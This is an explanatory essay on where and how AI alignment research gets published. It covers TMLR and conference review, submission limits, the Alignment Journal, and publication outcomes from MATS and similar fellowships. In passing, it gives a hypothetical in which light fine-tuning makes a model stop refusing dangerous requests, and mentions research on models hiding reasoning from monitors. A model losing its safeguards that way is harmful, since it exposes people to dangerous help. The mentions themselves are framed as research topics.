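Acceptance at a workshop like this one shows that a few reviewers, and probably an organiser, thought a paper was relevant and good enough to discuss. It was never strong evidence that the results were right. Even in 2024, before most of the AI-written text arrived, the workshop accepted nearly two-thirds of submissions, and reviewers could ignore the appendices where authors put many of their checks.

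By 2026, acceptance at a workshop could mean very different things. Papers accepted as virtual posters had met the workshop's standard, but a lenient AI-written review may have helped some of them. A spotlight is better evidence of quality, because the organisers chose it from a much larger pool than in 2024. Other accepted papers had already passed ICML's main conference review, so readers learned little more from the workshop's decision. A funder or admissions committee looking at a CV should therefore ask which kind of acceptance it was, and read the reviews if they are public.

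An unknown author's workshop acceptance will persuade a sceptical reader more if the author also publishes the code and can explain the purpose of each experiment without notes.

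## How do journals and main conferences judge such work?

An author seeking formal publication usually chooses between TMLR and the main programme of a large conference. TMLR's editors care mostly about whether a paper's claims are right. Conference reviewers also judge how important the finding is, and they reject a much larger share of papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the main track's acceptance rate as 24.5% (5,290 of 21,575 submissions). *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives TMLR's 2024 rate as 51%, or 69% excluding papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. Better submissions probably don't explain TMLR's higher rate, since some authors send it the papers they expect conferences to find unimportant.

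### TMLR's two questions

Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings as the paper explains them. A reviewer who is unsure about interest should assume that some readers would be. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat a benchmark record.

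If a paper claims more than its evidence supports, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Suppose an independent researcher finds that a little extra training on harmless jokes makes one small model stop refusing dangerous requests, and concludes that safety training in general is shallow. A reviewer will object that a result from one model isn't enough to support this conclusion. The researcher may not be able to afford to test ten models, but can limit the claim to the one tested. TMLR can still accept the paper with this narrower claim, whereas a conference reviewer might agree that the claim is true but consider it too minor.

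The same policy makes it easier to publish replications and negative results. If reviewers don't demand novelty, a researcher whose method failed has more reason to turn a forum post into a paper. A replication submitted to TMLR still has to teach readers something, so a class report has a better chance if it tests where a published method stops working than if it only reruns somebody's experiments. In 2024 TMLR gave 22 papers a certificate for reproducibility work, up from 8 the year before.

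Speculative posts do badly on the same two questions. A post arguing that future AI systems will probably hide their goals may interest many readers, but no experiment or proof supports it. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rules out "bold statements unsupported by empirical or rigorous evidence". Its list of suitable work includes experiments, theory, new ways to measure performance and surveys that draw new connections, but not position papers. An editor can also reject a paper immediately if TMLR has too few reviewers who know the subject, which is a risk for more unusual kinds of alignment theory.

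arXiv's computer science section now posts surveys only after they have passed peer review. A forum author who has written a survey of a scattered literature could submit it to TMLR first and, if it is accepted, use the acceptance to meet arXiv's requirement.

### What counts as overlap?

TMLR does not accept expanded versions of conference papers, or text, figures or results that the authors have already published at an archival venue or have under review at one. Preprints don't count as archival publications, and neither do workshop papers if the workshop has declared in writing that it is non-archival. The policy doesn't mention forum posts, but TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows work that is already online, provided that it isn't in another venue's official proceedings.

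Researchers who publish a paper through the archival option at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, can't later submit the same experiments to TMLR with a few more added.

### From submission to decision

An action editor at TMLR, the equivalent of a conference's area chair, should receive the paper within a week. If the paper passes a first look, the editor finds at least three reviewers and it becomes public on OpenReview without the authors' names. Authors can revise it as often as they like during the discussion that follows. The editor then accepts it, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects it. A rejected paper stays online, and its authors may add their names, but then they can't submit a revised version to TMLR.

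TMLR aims to decide on papers in about nine weeks. In 2024, its median for conference-length papers was 97 days, or nearly fourteen weeks, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS. TMLR papers longer than 12 pages took a median of 113 days. The wait had grown since 2023, and Cho and colleagues thought this might be because editors had trouble finding responsive reviewers.

*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) measures the last stage of this wait for 4,865 submissions, using OpenReview's public timestamps. TMLR tells authors that reviewers will make their recommendations within four weeks of the third review, and that editors should need about one more week. The median was 45 days, about 82% of papers took longer than five weeks, and one in ten took more than 72 days. Robertson excluded 571 papers that were still waiting, so the true waits are probably a little longer.

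TMLR rejected 27% of the papers it decided 15 to 35 days after the third review and about 31% of those that took 75 to 100 days, so a long wait is only a slightly bad sign. Authors who need the result for a job or grant application should allow at least four months from submission. They should also avoid planning to submit in December, because TMLR closed to new submissions from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 and took a similar break the year before.

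### From TMLR to a conference poster

Machine learning journals used to have a disadvantage because authors couldn't present their work at a poster and discuss it in person. In 2024, ICLR began inviting a few TMLR authors to present, starting with those whose papers had won the journal's top certificates. In October 2025, TMLR joined a wider scheme with all three large conferences.

A TMLR paper qualifies for presentation at the conferences if the journal has given it a Journal-to-Conference, Featured or Outstanding certificate. The first depends on whether the reviewers and editor think the work is appropriate for the conferences, so a paper's importance matters more for this certificate than for acceptance. TMLR can therefore accept a modest paper without giving it a certificate.

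Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray set out the other conditions in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*. TMLR must have published the paper in the last two calendar years or so, and the paper can't extend an earlier conference paper. The author asks to present at one conference. Nobody reviews the paper again, and each conference accepts every eligible request until it has filled 150 places. NeurIPS has 64 TMLR papers and 16 from an older journal, JMLR, in its 2026 journal track, which is well below the limit. The author gets a poster, but the paper doesn't enter the conference's proceedings, and a CV would still list it as a TMLR publication.

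Replications can reach NeurIPS through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018 and is an official NeurIPS track for the first time in 2026. According to NeurIPS, authors must first have a reproducibility paper accepted by TMLR with no more than minor revisions. They present only in Sydney, one of the conference's three sites. A forum author who has carefully checked someone else's result can therefore present that work at NeurIPS, which would have been hard a few years ago.

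### TMLR's yearly quota

Like the interpretability workshop, TMLR has received many more papers by people working alone. In a comment under Arditi and colleagues' study of that workshop, someone writing on TMLR's behalf reported that single-author papers at the journal had increased 13-fold in one year. The comment didn't include a starting number, so the rise could be from a low base. TMLR responded in 2026 by limiting how many papers each author can submit per calendar year.

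Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, worked out the rule. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make* (Shah, 2026) begins with the faults of two simpler rules. Many conferences count each paper in full against every co-author's limit, so a supervisor who reaches the limit can block junior colleagues who have submitted almost nothing. Dividing each paper equally among its co-authors makes it tempting to add names, because a paper with twenty names counts as only a twentieth of a paper for each person.

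Shah looks for a charge between these two by asking how much credit an author gets. In a model that fits survey data from several fields, the lead author of a paper with a authors receives 1/H(a) of the credit, where

H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

With three authors, the lead author gets 1/1.83 of the credit, or about 55%. If the charge falls at the same rate, adding names doesn't help a lead author, because every extra name lets them submit more papers but reduces their credit for each one by as much.

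TMLR uses a more generous version, in which each author pays

cost(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

from a yearly budget of 2. The editors decided that somebody who always works alone should get two submissions a year, and somebody whose papers all have nine authors should get nine. That fixes p at about 0.54. A solo paper costs 1, which is half the budget. For nine authors the sum in the formula comes to 4.5, so each of them pays 0.22, a ninth of the budget.

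| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

An independent researcher who submits a solo paper in January and a paper with one colleague in May has 0.41 left in their budget. They can still join a four-author paper, which uses 0.37, but not a three-author one. A team can't submit if any author has too little budget left.

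The drawback of this generosity is that when p is below 1, a lead author can gain credit by padding the author list. Under the credit model, two solo papers earn their author 2 units of credit, while nine papers with eight extra names on each earn the lead author about 3.2. TMLR recognises only people who made a substantial intellectual contribution as legitimate authors, but editors can't easily tell who did. The scheme would take some coordination, though, because the lead author needs nine papers and eight friends willing to use their own budgets.

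For honest independent researchers, the worst part of TMLR's annual submission limit is that it counts papers that editors reject without review, and counts a revised version of a rejected paper as a new submission. A solo author who is rejected in March and resubmits in August has therefore used up the year's limit on one project. Reviewers and action editors can submit twice as many papers. Cho and colleagues mention inviting all first authors of TMLR papers to become reviewers, so newcomers may have to get one paper accepted before they can benefit from the higher limit.

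### What do conference reviewers score?

ICLR's organisers distinguish a paper's correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence accompanies its main claims, from its significance, meaning whether the finding is "new, unexpected, and important". They consider correctness mostly objective, though sometimes very laborious to check, and significance entirely subjective. Review forms can be more detailed. In 2025 NeurIPS asked reviewers to score quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, and to give an overall score.

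Reviewers are most likely to fault forum work on its significance. Readers of the Alignment Forum already believe that it matters whether a model can hide its reasoning from a monitor, but a conference reviewer who normally works on image recognition may not, and has perhaps five other papers to read. The author therefore has to explain in the introduction why the problem matters, as Nanda and his colleagues did in their grokking paper.

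Conferences also give authors less opportunity to answer objections. After NeurIPS 2025, some authors complained that area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, had raised their own objections that authors had no chance to answer. The programme chairs replied that allowing answers would have added weeks to a fixed timetable.

ICLR is the closest of the three to a forum. It makes reviews public, and anyone with an account can join the discussion under their own name while authors revise their papers. For the 2027 conference, ICLR limits the main text to nine pages and desk-rejects papers that go over. Submissions closed on 16 September 2026, reviews came out on 29 October, and decisions are due on 9 December. That is twelve weeks, two fewer than TMLR's median. But ICLR is only faster for authors who have a finished paper by mid-September. Those who finish in October have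 to look for another conference or wait most of a year.

ICLR also makes rejections public. After the decisions, it attaches names to every submission and keeps the papers and reviews online permanently. Withdrawing a paper after the deadline doesn't keep it anonymous, because ICLR then reveals the authors immediately. A harsh public review can hurt a newcomer more than an established professor, because it might appear just below the forum post when a funder searches the newcomer's name.

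### Does a forum post break anonymity?

A public post doesn't disqualify a paper from double-blind review at ICLR or TMLR. ICLR allows papers whose earlier versions appeared on websites without peer review or at workshops without proceedings, and authors may post a paper on arXiv while it is under review. But ICLR rejects any paper whose main text or supplementary material reveals who wrote it.

If an author's forum post is earlier, related work, the paper should cite it in the third person, as though somebody else had written it. If the post is nearly the same as the paper, the paper should not mention it, since ICLR allows a nearly identical preprint only if the submission doesn't refer to it explicitly. The author should also check for links to code, which are easy to overlook, and can replace them with an uploaded file or an anonymous copy of the repository.

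If a TMLR reviewer has come across the work by chance and thinks this will influence the review, they should tell the action editor, who may find a replacement.

In alignment this could lose the journal some of its best reviewers. Few people know the subject well, and many of them read the forums, so the person most able to judge a paper is also quite likely to have read the post. Double-blind review then does little to hide the identity of a well-known author. It probably still works for obscure authors whose posts got few upvotes, and they have more reason to want it.

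### Where can a conceptual piece go?

Some conferences have a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. ICML started one in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Acceptance to one of these tracks should also meet the requirements of arXiv's computer science section. The 2025 proposal that conferences set up a track for refutations and critiques is an example of a position paper, since it recommends a specific action to machine learning researchers and gives reasons.

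Many forum posts argue for something harder to act on, such as a particular way of thinking about what an agent is. Their authors would need to work out what a machine learning researcher should do differently if the argument is right. If the answer is "nothing yet", a philosophy journal is probably a better venue.

ICLR has run a track for blog posts since 2022, in which authors submit a web page for review instead of a PDF. The track began as a way to explain or criticise research that ICLR had already published, and the first call barred people from writing about their own work. Later calls have been somewhat broader, but the track still suits a clear explanation or careful criticism of someone else's method better than a new experiment.

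Conferences have occasionally given alignment its own track. AAAI, a general AI conference, ran one for its 2026 meeting, with papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November. It sent a first round of rejections in September, before authors could respond.

### ICLR's limit on newcomers

For its 2027 conference, ICLR let each author submit only one paper that had no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needed at least one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers the main conferences and journals in machine learning, language, vision and robotics. Each author could submit at most 20 papers in total, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before.

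The organisers were short of reviewers. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The organisers acknowledge that many of these submissions were excellent, but say that many others were clearly poor or AI-generated.

Two other figures suggest that the rule is milder than it sounds. Only about 15% of the papers without a reviewer had a single author, and about 40% had an author with more than one such paper, so the limit wouldn't have affected the other 60%. But the figures don't match the new rule exactly. ICLR got them by comparing author lists with the final reviewing committee, so they include people who were qualified to review but didn't serve. The success rate of genuine newcomers could be higher or lower.

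The rule makes the most difference to small groups of independent researchers who work on several projects together. Three newcomers who wrote two good papers together can submit only one of them. If they submit both, ICLR picks at random which to reject. If a newcomer instead wrote one paper with two friends and another with two different friends, rejecting either paper deprives two people of their only submission, although neither of them broke the limit. In *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than three authors a conference can't always avoid harming co-authors who kept to the limit, and they warn that early-career researchers may suffer most.

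A physicist with thirty journal articles still counts as a newcomer if none appeared at a listed venue, and ICLR admits that established researchers from other disciplines may lose out. A fellow whose mentor is a published co-author, however, doesn't face the limit. This gives independent researchers a reason to look for a senior co-author, and senior people can ask for something in return. The organisers say they are watching for "gift authorships", in which a qualified reviewer joins a paper without having worked on it.

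A more honest way around the one-paper limit is to publish in TMLR, which is on ICLR's list. A newcomer who gets a careful replication into TMLR becomes a qualified reviewer, and the limit no longer applies to any paper they co-author. In return, someone on each of those papers has to sign up to review at least three others. Workshop papers almost certainly don't count toward qualifying, however good the workshop.

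Other venues are going in the same direction. ICML required every 2026 submission to nominate a qualified reviewer from among its authors. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, went further in October 2026 and now guarantees review only to papers submitted with a qualified person who will do reviewing work and vouch that the paper is ready. Each person can do this for at most two papers. ICLR's one free submission is fairly welcoming by comparison.

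### A journal from the forums

The Alignment Journal grew out of dissatisfaction with all of these venues. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, have planned much of it in public on LessWrong. The eight senior editors include professors from MIT and Stanford, as well as Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who both write on the Alignment Forum. Paul Christiano is one of its advisers.

The Alignment Journal's scope is nearly the reverse of TMLR's. According to the journal, a paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. That could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal welcomes work in decision theory, the theory of agents and moral philosophy, experiments that test such a claim, and rigorous studies of misbehaviour in the most advanced models.

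Editors judge papers on correctness, insight into how intelligent systems work, and value. To meet the standard for value, a paper should be one that at least some alignment researchers have nothing more valuable to read than at the moment. The editors tell authors whose papers are merely sound to submit elsewhere.

They also publish a list of what they will usually reject without review:

- benchmarks and datasets
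- tests of what a model can or tends to do, with no theoretical advance
- interpretability papers that report what the researchers found in a network, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

Much of what appears on LessWrong is on that list. The joke experiment from earlier would fail here. MacKinlay and Riedel's team also said at the outset that they didn't yet plan to accept replications of experiments. They do want refutations of published results, impossibility proofs, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Failed attempts of this kind are especially hard to publish elsewhere.

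Before submitting, authors must post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, PhilPapers or one of three other archives. This rule could have shut out conceptual papers in computer science, which arXiv takes only after a journal has accepted them, but the editors make an exception when the appropriate archive doesn't take that type of paper. They are also more flexible than TMLR about earlier publication, and will consider a substantially extended conference paper.

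Reviewers know who the authors are. The founders consider hiding names hopeless now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a paper. They are probably right about famous authors, but unknown authors lose some protection against reviewers who are impressed by reputation.

More unusually, the Alignment Journal's founders propose to pay for reviews. They suggested a starting formula of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. A solid review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also writes the short public assessment that accompanies each accepted paper. Authors who can't agree with the reviewer on that assessment can withdraw their paper.

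The journal's founders expected to pay reviewers around $3,000 per paper. They had already tried paying about $850 per paper for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The conference's deadlines may have sped up the reports as much as the money did, so the trial is weak evidence of whether payment will work at a journal without such deadlines.

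The editors began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, three times as fast as TMLR, but it is too early to tell whether they can. For now, an acceptance there will mean most to people who already know of the editors. It doesn't make the author a qualified reviewer at ICLR because the journal isn't on ICLR's list, though ICLR invites authors to suggest additions.

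## How do MATS and similar programmes lead fellows to write papers?

Mentored fellowships can give newcomers a published co-author, which makes arXiv's endorsement rule and ICLR's submission limit much easier to deal with. MATS, one of the largest such fellowships in alignment, began in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, and many fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that it had supported over 500 researchers, who had co-written more than 160 papers.

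MATS doesn't require anyone to write a paper, but at most stages of the programme fellows can benefit from writing one or from having written one before they applied.

### Who gets in?

An unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026 gives the fullest account of how MATS chooses its fellows. MATS (2026) almost certainly produced it, since it uses applicants' scores and mentors' private evaluations, which an outsider wouldn't have. One part, *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, also describes an outside test as coming from "a process not derived from ours". Some of the working notes read like a coding agent's, and the written conclusions sometimes disagree with the tables, so it's worth checking the conclusions against them.

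About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the remaining applicants' materials. Roughly the top 600 could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. According to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants until MATS added some central review for the ninth cohort, in winter 2026.

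For empirical research, the score was a weighted average:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the mentors' topics, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical execution and 6 for soft skills would total 7.35 with directly relevant experience, but 5.75 with distant experience. A paper on alignment is an obvious way to show both research skill and relevance, though papers aren't part of the formula.

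Reviewers had also scored some earlier applicants' publication records separately. The analysis recommends keeping that score because it gave the most consistent signal across cohorts. It recommends putting less weight on a standard coding test, which in three cohorts predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. If MATS follows both recommendations, earlier papers will probably count for more. MATS still tells applicants that they don't need experience in AI safety.

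### What do mentors want from a project?

A fellow's mentor probably matters more than any programme rule. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda. Some streams lead almost directly to a paper. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, give fellows about a week to try them, and match fellows to projects in the second week. Fellows in this stream often get funding and mentoring after the main programme to finish their project, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper".

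Mentors have usually written papers before and know roughly how much evidence reviewers will want. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so help with their research and a share in any resulting paper are presumably much of what they get in return.

In other streams, a long report may well be more useful to fellows than a nine-page conference paper. In autumn 2026, one group of mentors offered projects that would build on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might develop. Another group wanted research on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens, and hoped for fellows who might use their findings to start an organisation.

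Fellows usually meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who check on progress, help with stalled projects and can advise on conference submissions. This advice matters most to fellows who have never submitted a paper, because their mentor will probably spend the meetings on the research.

### The research plan and the poster

MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through the programme. In summer 2023, they had to explain which AI risk the work addressed, how the research would reduce it, and exactly what they intended to do. A MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, and fellows lost the most marks on the first two. Conference reviewers would instead have asked mostly about baselines, controls and earlier work.

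The plan therefore pushes fellows to think more about whether their project matters for alignment than about how to publish it. It helps with publication indirectly, because fellows can reuse it to apply for a grant that pays for the months they spend writing the paper. One of the programme's alumni complained that the proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

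Fellows present their work at a symposium at the end of the programme. In 2023 they gave ten-minute talks. At the symposium for the winter 2026 cohort, on 28 March, several teams gave talks based on their research plans and all 87 fellows contributed to a poster session. MATS (2026) lists 54 posters, including 17 on interpretability, 13 on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and 8 on governance. Many fellows must therefore have shared a poster, and may go on to share a paper.

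A poster is good preparation for a workshop because the fellow has to choose a main claim, pick a few figures to support it and defend it to strangers. This is some of the work Nanda had to do to turn his grokking post into a paper.

According to MATS's January account, places in the extension depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and the poster. About 75% of fellows continue, and the extension makes up around 60% of the total time people spend in MATS.

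### The extension of 2024

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper, and fellows know that this can hurt their careers. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, a larger number than at the start. MATS found that more than 60% saw the same obstacle at the end of the next programme, in early 2024.

According to MATS, the extension that followed officially ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got in, on the basis of their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found outside funding. Most said they wanted to stay because their research had only just gained momentum and was far from publishable.

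In the first half, submissions were due by 22 May for NeurIPS and by 29 May for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML. A fellow who started on time had just over seven weeks to finish a NeurIPS paper and one more week to prepare a version for the workshop. The workshop's rules allowed fellows to submit the same project to both. The workshop also suited this cohort unusually well, since 52% of the presentations at their symposium involved interpretability.

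MATS imposed hardly any structure of its own during these months, and fellows organised much of their time around conference deadlines. MATS says these deadlines "tend to be important milestones for scholars". Research managers met fellows weekly and increasingly helped with conference submissions, while mentors generally became less involved. MATS later considered scoping projects to fit the deadlines.

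Working towards a NeurIPS deadline would probably get more papers finished, but fellows might then choose questions they can answer by May. The deadline is much more helpful to a fellow with three more experiments to run than to one with a hard theoretical problem.

Around 75% of the fellows published their results, but MATS counted blog posts and code as well as papers. The number with peer-reviewed papers is less clear. MATS writes in its summary that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the fellows, but later in the same account it gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper.

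The lower figure is more likely. Sixteen fellows answered MATS's survey at the end of the extension, and 18 answered about five months later. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 comes to 57%, but 8 out of 14 does, and 14 out of 18 is close to the 75% who published anything. If MATS calculated the figure this way, the 57% represents eight people, some of whom may have had workshop papers.

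Many fellows said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work that outsiders could judge. Five months after it ended, about a third of the 18 who answered were doing independent research, and three were unemployed. MATS alumni advised later fellows to consider publishing because a good reputation would help them afterwards.

### What do alumni say about their publications?

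MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. The 68% includes forum posts as well as papers, so the share who had written papers was lower.

We also don't know whether the 54% of alumni who didn't answer have published. If none of them had, the rate for all alumni would be about 31%, and if all of them had, it would be about 85%. Neither extreme is plausible. People with a publication to report were probably more willing to answer, so the rate for all alumni is probably lower than the rate among those who answered.

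MATS asked respondents whether their publication would have happened without the programme, and 78% said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not. That percentage presumably covers only those who answered the question, because only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything. The combined figure also doesn't show how many people chose each answer, and someone who chose "possibly" may believe that the paper very likely would have happened anyway.

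Only 10% of respondents thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Only 8% said the programme had made the publication much better. These answers are guesses about what respondents would have done without MATS, and those who enjoyed the programme may overestimate its effect.

Respondents can more easily report accurately whether they met a collaborator, and 63% had met one through the programme. These collaborations may be one of MATS's more lasting effects on publication, since a fellow can write several papers with the same people after leaving. One respondent said that a workshop paper written at MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. Another had ten project ideas and didn't want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

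In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked separately about papers at top conferences. Of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort, about 64% reported a publication after MATS and 33% reported a top conference paper. So roughly half of those who had published had a paper at a top conference, assuming none of them counted a workshop paper as a conference paper. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it overrepresents engaged and successful alumni.

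When asked in this survey how MATS had helped them, alumni mentioned greater research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional connections 24 times. According to the accompanying summary, they named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the counts for connections and credentials are added together.

### How do publication rates differ between cohorts?

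MATS also keeps its own record of what fellows publish, which doesn't depend on their survey answers. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* breaks this record down by the last phase each person attended. Rows with labels ending in ".1" appear to cover extension fellows, since MATS numbers the extension that way elsewhere.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, extension fellows |
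|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figure yet |

The figures drop for the most recent cohorts mainly because those fellows have had less time to publish. MATS notes that the sixth cohort had had about two years and the ninth about six months. Six months is a high estimate, because the analysis is from 10 May, only six weeks after the ninth cohort's symposium on 28 March. The 87 people in the ninth cohort's row also include everyone who was about to start an extension, whereas the earlier rows list extension fellows separately.

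In cohorts 5 to 8, 75% of extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months surely helped some people finish. But MATS had also picked extension fellows partly because their mentors endorsed them and their plans were promising, so they would probably have published more often than the others even without the extension. Some fellows may have left because their project hadn't worked.

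MATS then tested whether a model could have predicted from fellows' applications who would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model scored the published fellow higher between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Guessing would be right half the time.

Those figures overstate how well the model predicts, because MATS tested it on the same people it had used to build it. The eighth cohort's figure is based on just 21 people, with a margin of error from 56% to 97%. The score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the prediction in the eighth and ninth cohorts, which had also had the least time to finish papers. Someone who arrives with experience of writing papers may simply finish the next one sooner, and the advantage could shrink once everybody else has had two years.

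Totals for the whole programme are more impressive but harder to interpret. MATS papers had 7,800 citations in January 2026, and the programme now advertises more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. It also reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each. But the median fellow in most cohorts had one or two publications, and a few highly cited papers can account for much of the citation total. MATS's mentors are also established researchers whose work people would cite anyway.

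### Programmes that make a paper the goal

LASR Labs, a full-time 13-week programme in London, leaves much less to the mentor. It puts participants in teams of three or four, and every team has to write a paper. Participants spend the first week reading about and criticising possible projects, and LASR then forms teams based on their preferences. For its round starting in January 2027, LASR asks each team to submit its work as a preprint, which doesn't need peer review, or as a workshop or conference paper.

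LASR Labs reports its results unusually clearly, though in recruitment posts. It says that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted, at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that all five of its 2024 papers got into workshops. It reported that half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS, and later said that it had three papers in the main conference that year, one of them chosen for a talk. The 2025 results therefore look like an improvement on the workshop acceptances of 2024.

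Three months is a short time to research and write a paper, so teams can't wait for a difficult question to become clear. Supervisors also have a reason to propose projects that will yield a result however the experiments turn out. But fellows who have never published learn to finish a project and get evidence that they can do it again.

Algoverse, a company that teaches research to high school and university students, is a more extreme example. It charges $3,325 for a 12-week online course, Futurism reported, and expects students to submit work to AI conferences. MATS and LASR, by contrast, pay their participants. Algoverse isn't an alignment fellowship, but many of its students write about alignment topics such as deception and sycophancy.

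Algoverse (2025) announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. It lists the papers under headings like "Mechanistic Interpretability", "LLM Evaluation" and "Reliable ML", which appear to be the names of workshops. Several papers appear under two headings, which is possible only at non-archival workshops. Algoverse nonetheless describes NeurIPS as the most prestigious conference in the field and associates its publications with Google DeepMind and leading universities.

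By December, Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, had claimed 113 papers for the year, including 89 at that month's conference, according to The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025). Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year, let alone help write them. Some of the students' work may still be good, since two of the eight papers listed under mechanistic interpretability were spotlights.

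Someone who pays for a course in the hope of publishing a paper has little reason to choose one workshop that is hard to get into over three that are easy. Algoverse advertises that the previous year's authors went on to Stanford and other leading universities. An admissions officer who sees "NeurIPS 2025" on an application may not know that the workshops have different standards from the main conference.

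### Should people judge AI Safety Camp by its papers?

Some programmes let teams decide what to produce. SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time remote projects, and Apart Research runs short research hackathons and helps some teams develop what they made. Both have led to papers, but participants can finish without writing one. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, brings together part-time teams. A project from its fourth edition on extracting human preferences ended as a LessWrong post, while one from its fifth became an ICML paper about AI agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal.

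In a forum discussion, a critic judged the quality of the camp's research partly by its publications at selective venues. An organiser replied that the camp did not focus on publishing at those venues, and that they did not necessarily select for research that helps prevent human extinction. The organiser asked the critic to read some of the posts and judge them directly.

The critic answered that most of the posts were on unfamiliar subjects, and that anyone without the time or expertise to judge them has to rely on some kind of social proof, which the critic admitted has flaws. In areas that people already care about, though, peer review is a basic check that work is new, clear and good enough to count as real research. The critic also thought going to conferences had been very useful for meeting experienced researchers and getting a sense of the field.

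The critic did assess one of the camp's posts, and found it slightly worse than a post of their own that had taken nine person-weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish. They estimated that the camp's post had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team put it at 12 to 15, and added that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning. By the team's estimate, the camp's post took about one and a half times as long as the critic's. One post isn't enough to judge the whole camp.

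The organiser also worried that quick, confident verdicts on outsiders could create an echo chamber, and thought that important ideas have sometimes looked strange at first. Another researcher had argued that advanced AI could never be controlled well enough to stay safe, and the critic gave more than 90% odds that the argument was the work of a crank, while admitting to not understanding it.

Each side is right about a different kind of work. ML reviewers can check an experiment on a neural network, so a team that could submit one but never does is missing out on useful criticism. Conference reviewers are much less help with an argument that alignment is impossible, and a rejection would be little evidence against it. Papers are also a poor measure of a camp that mainly exists to let beginners try out research for ten hours a week. But funders still have to decide what to measure instead.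 The organiser suggests reading the posts, but the people who would do that have very little time.

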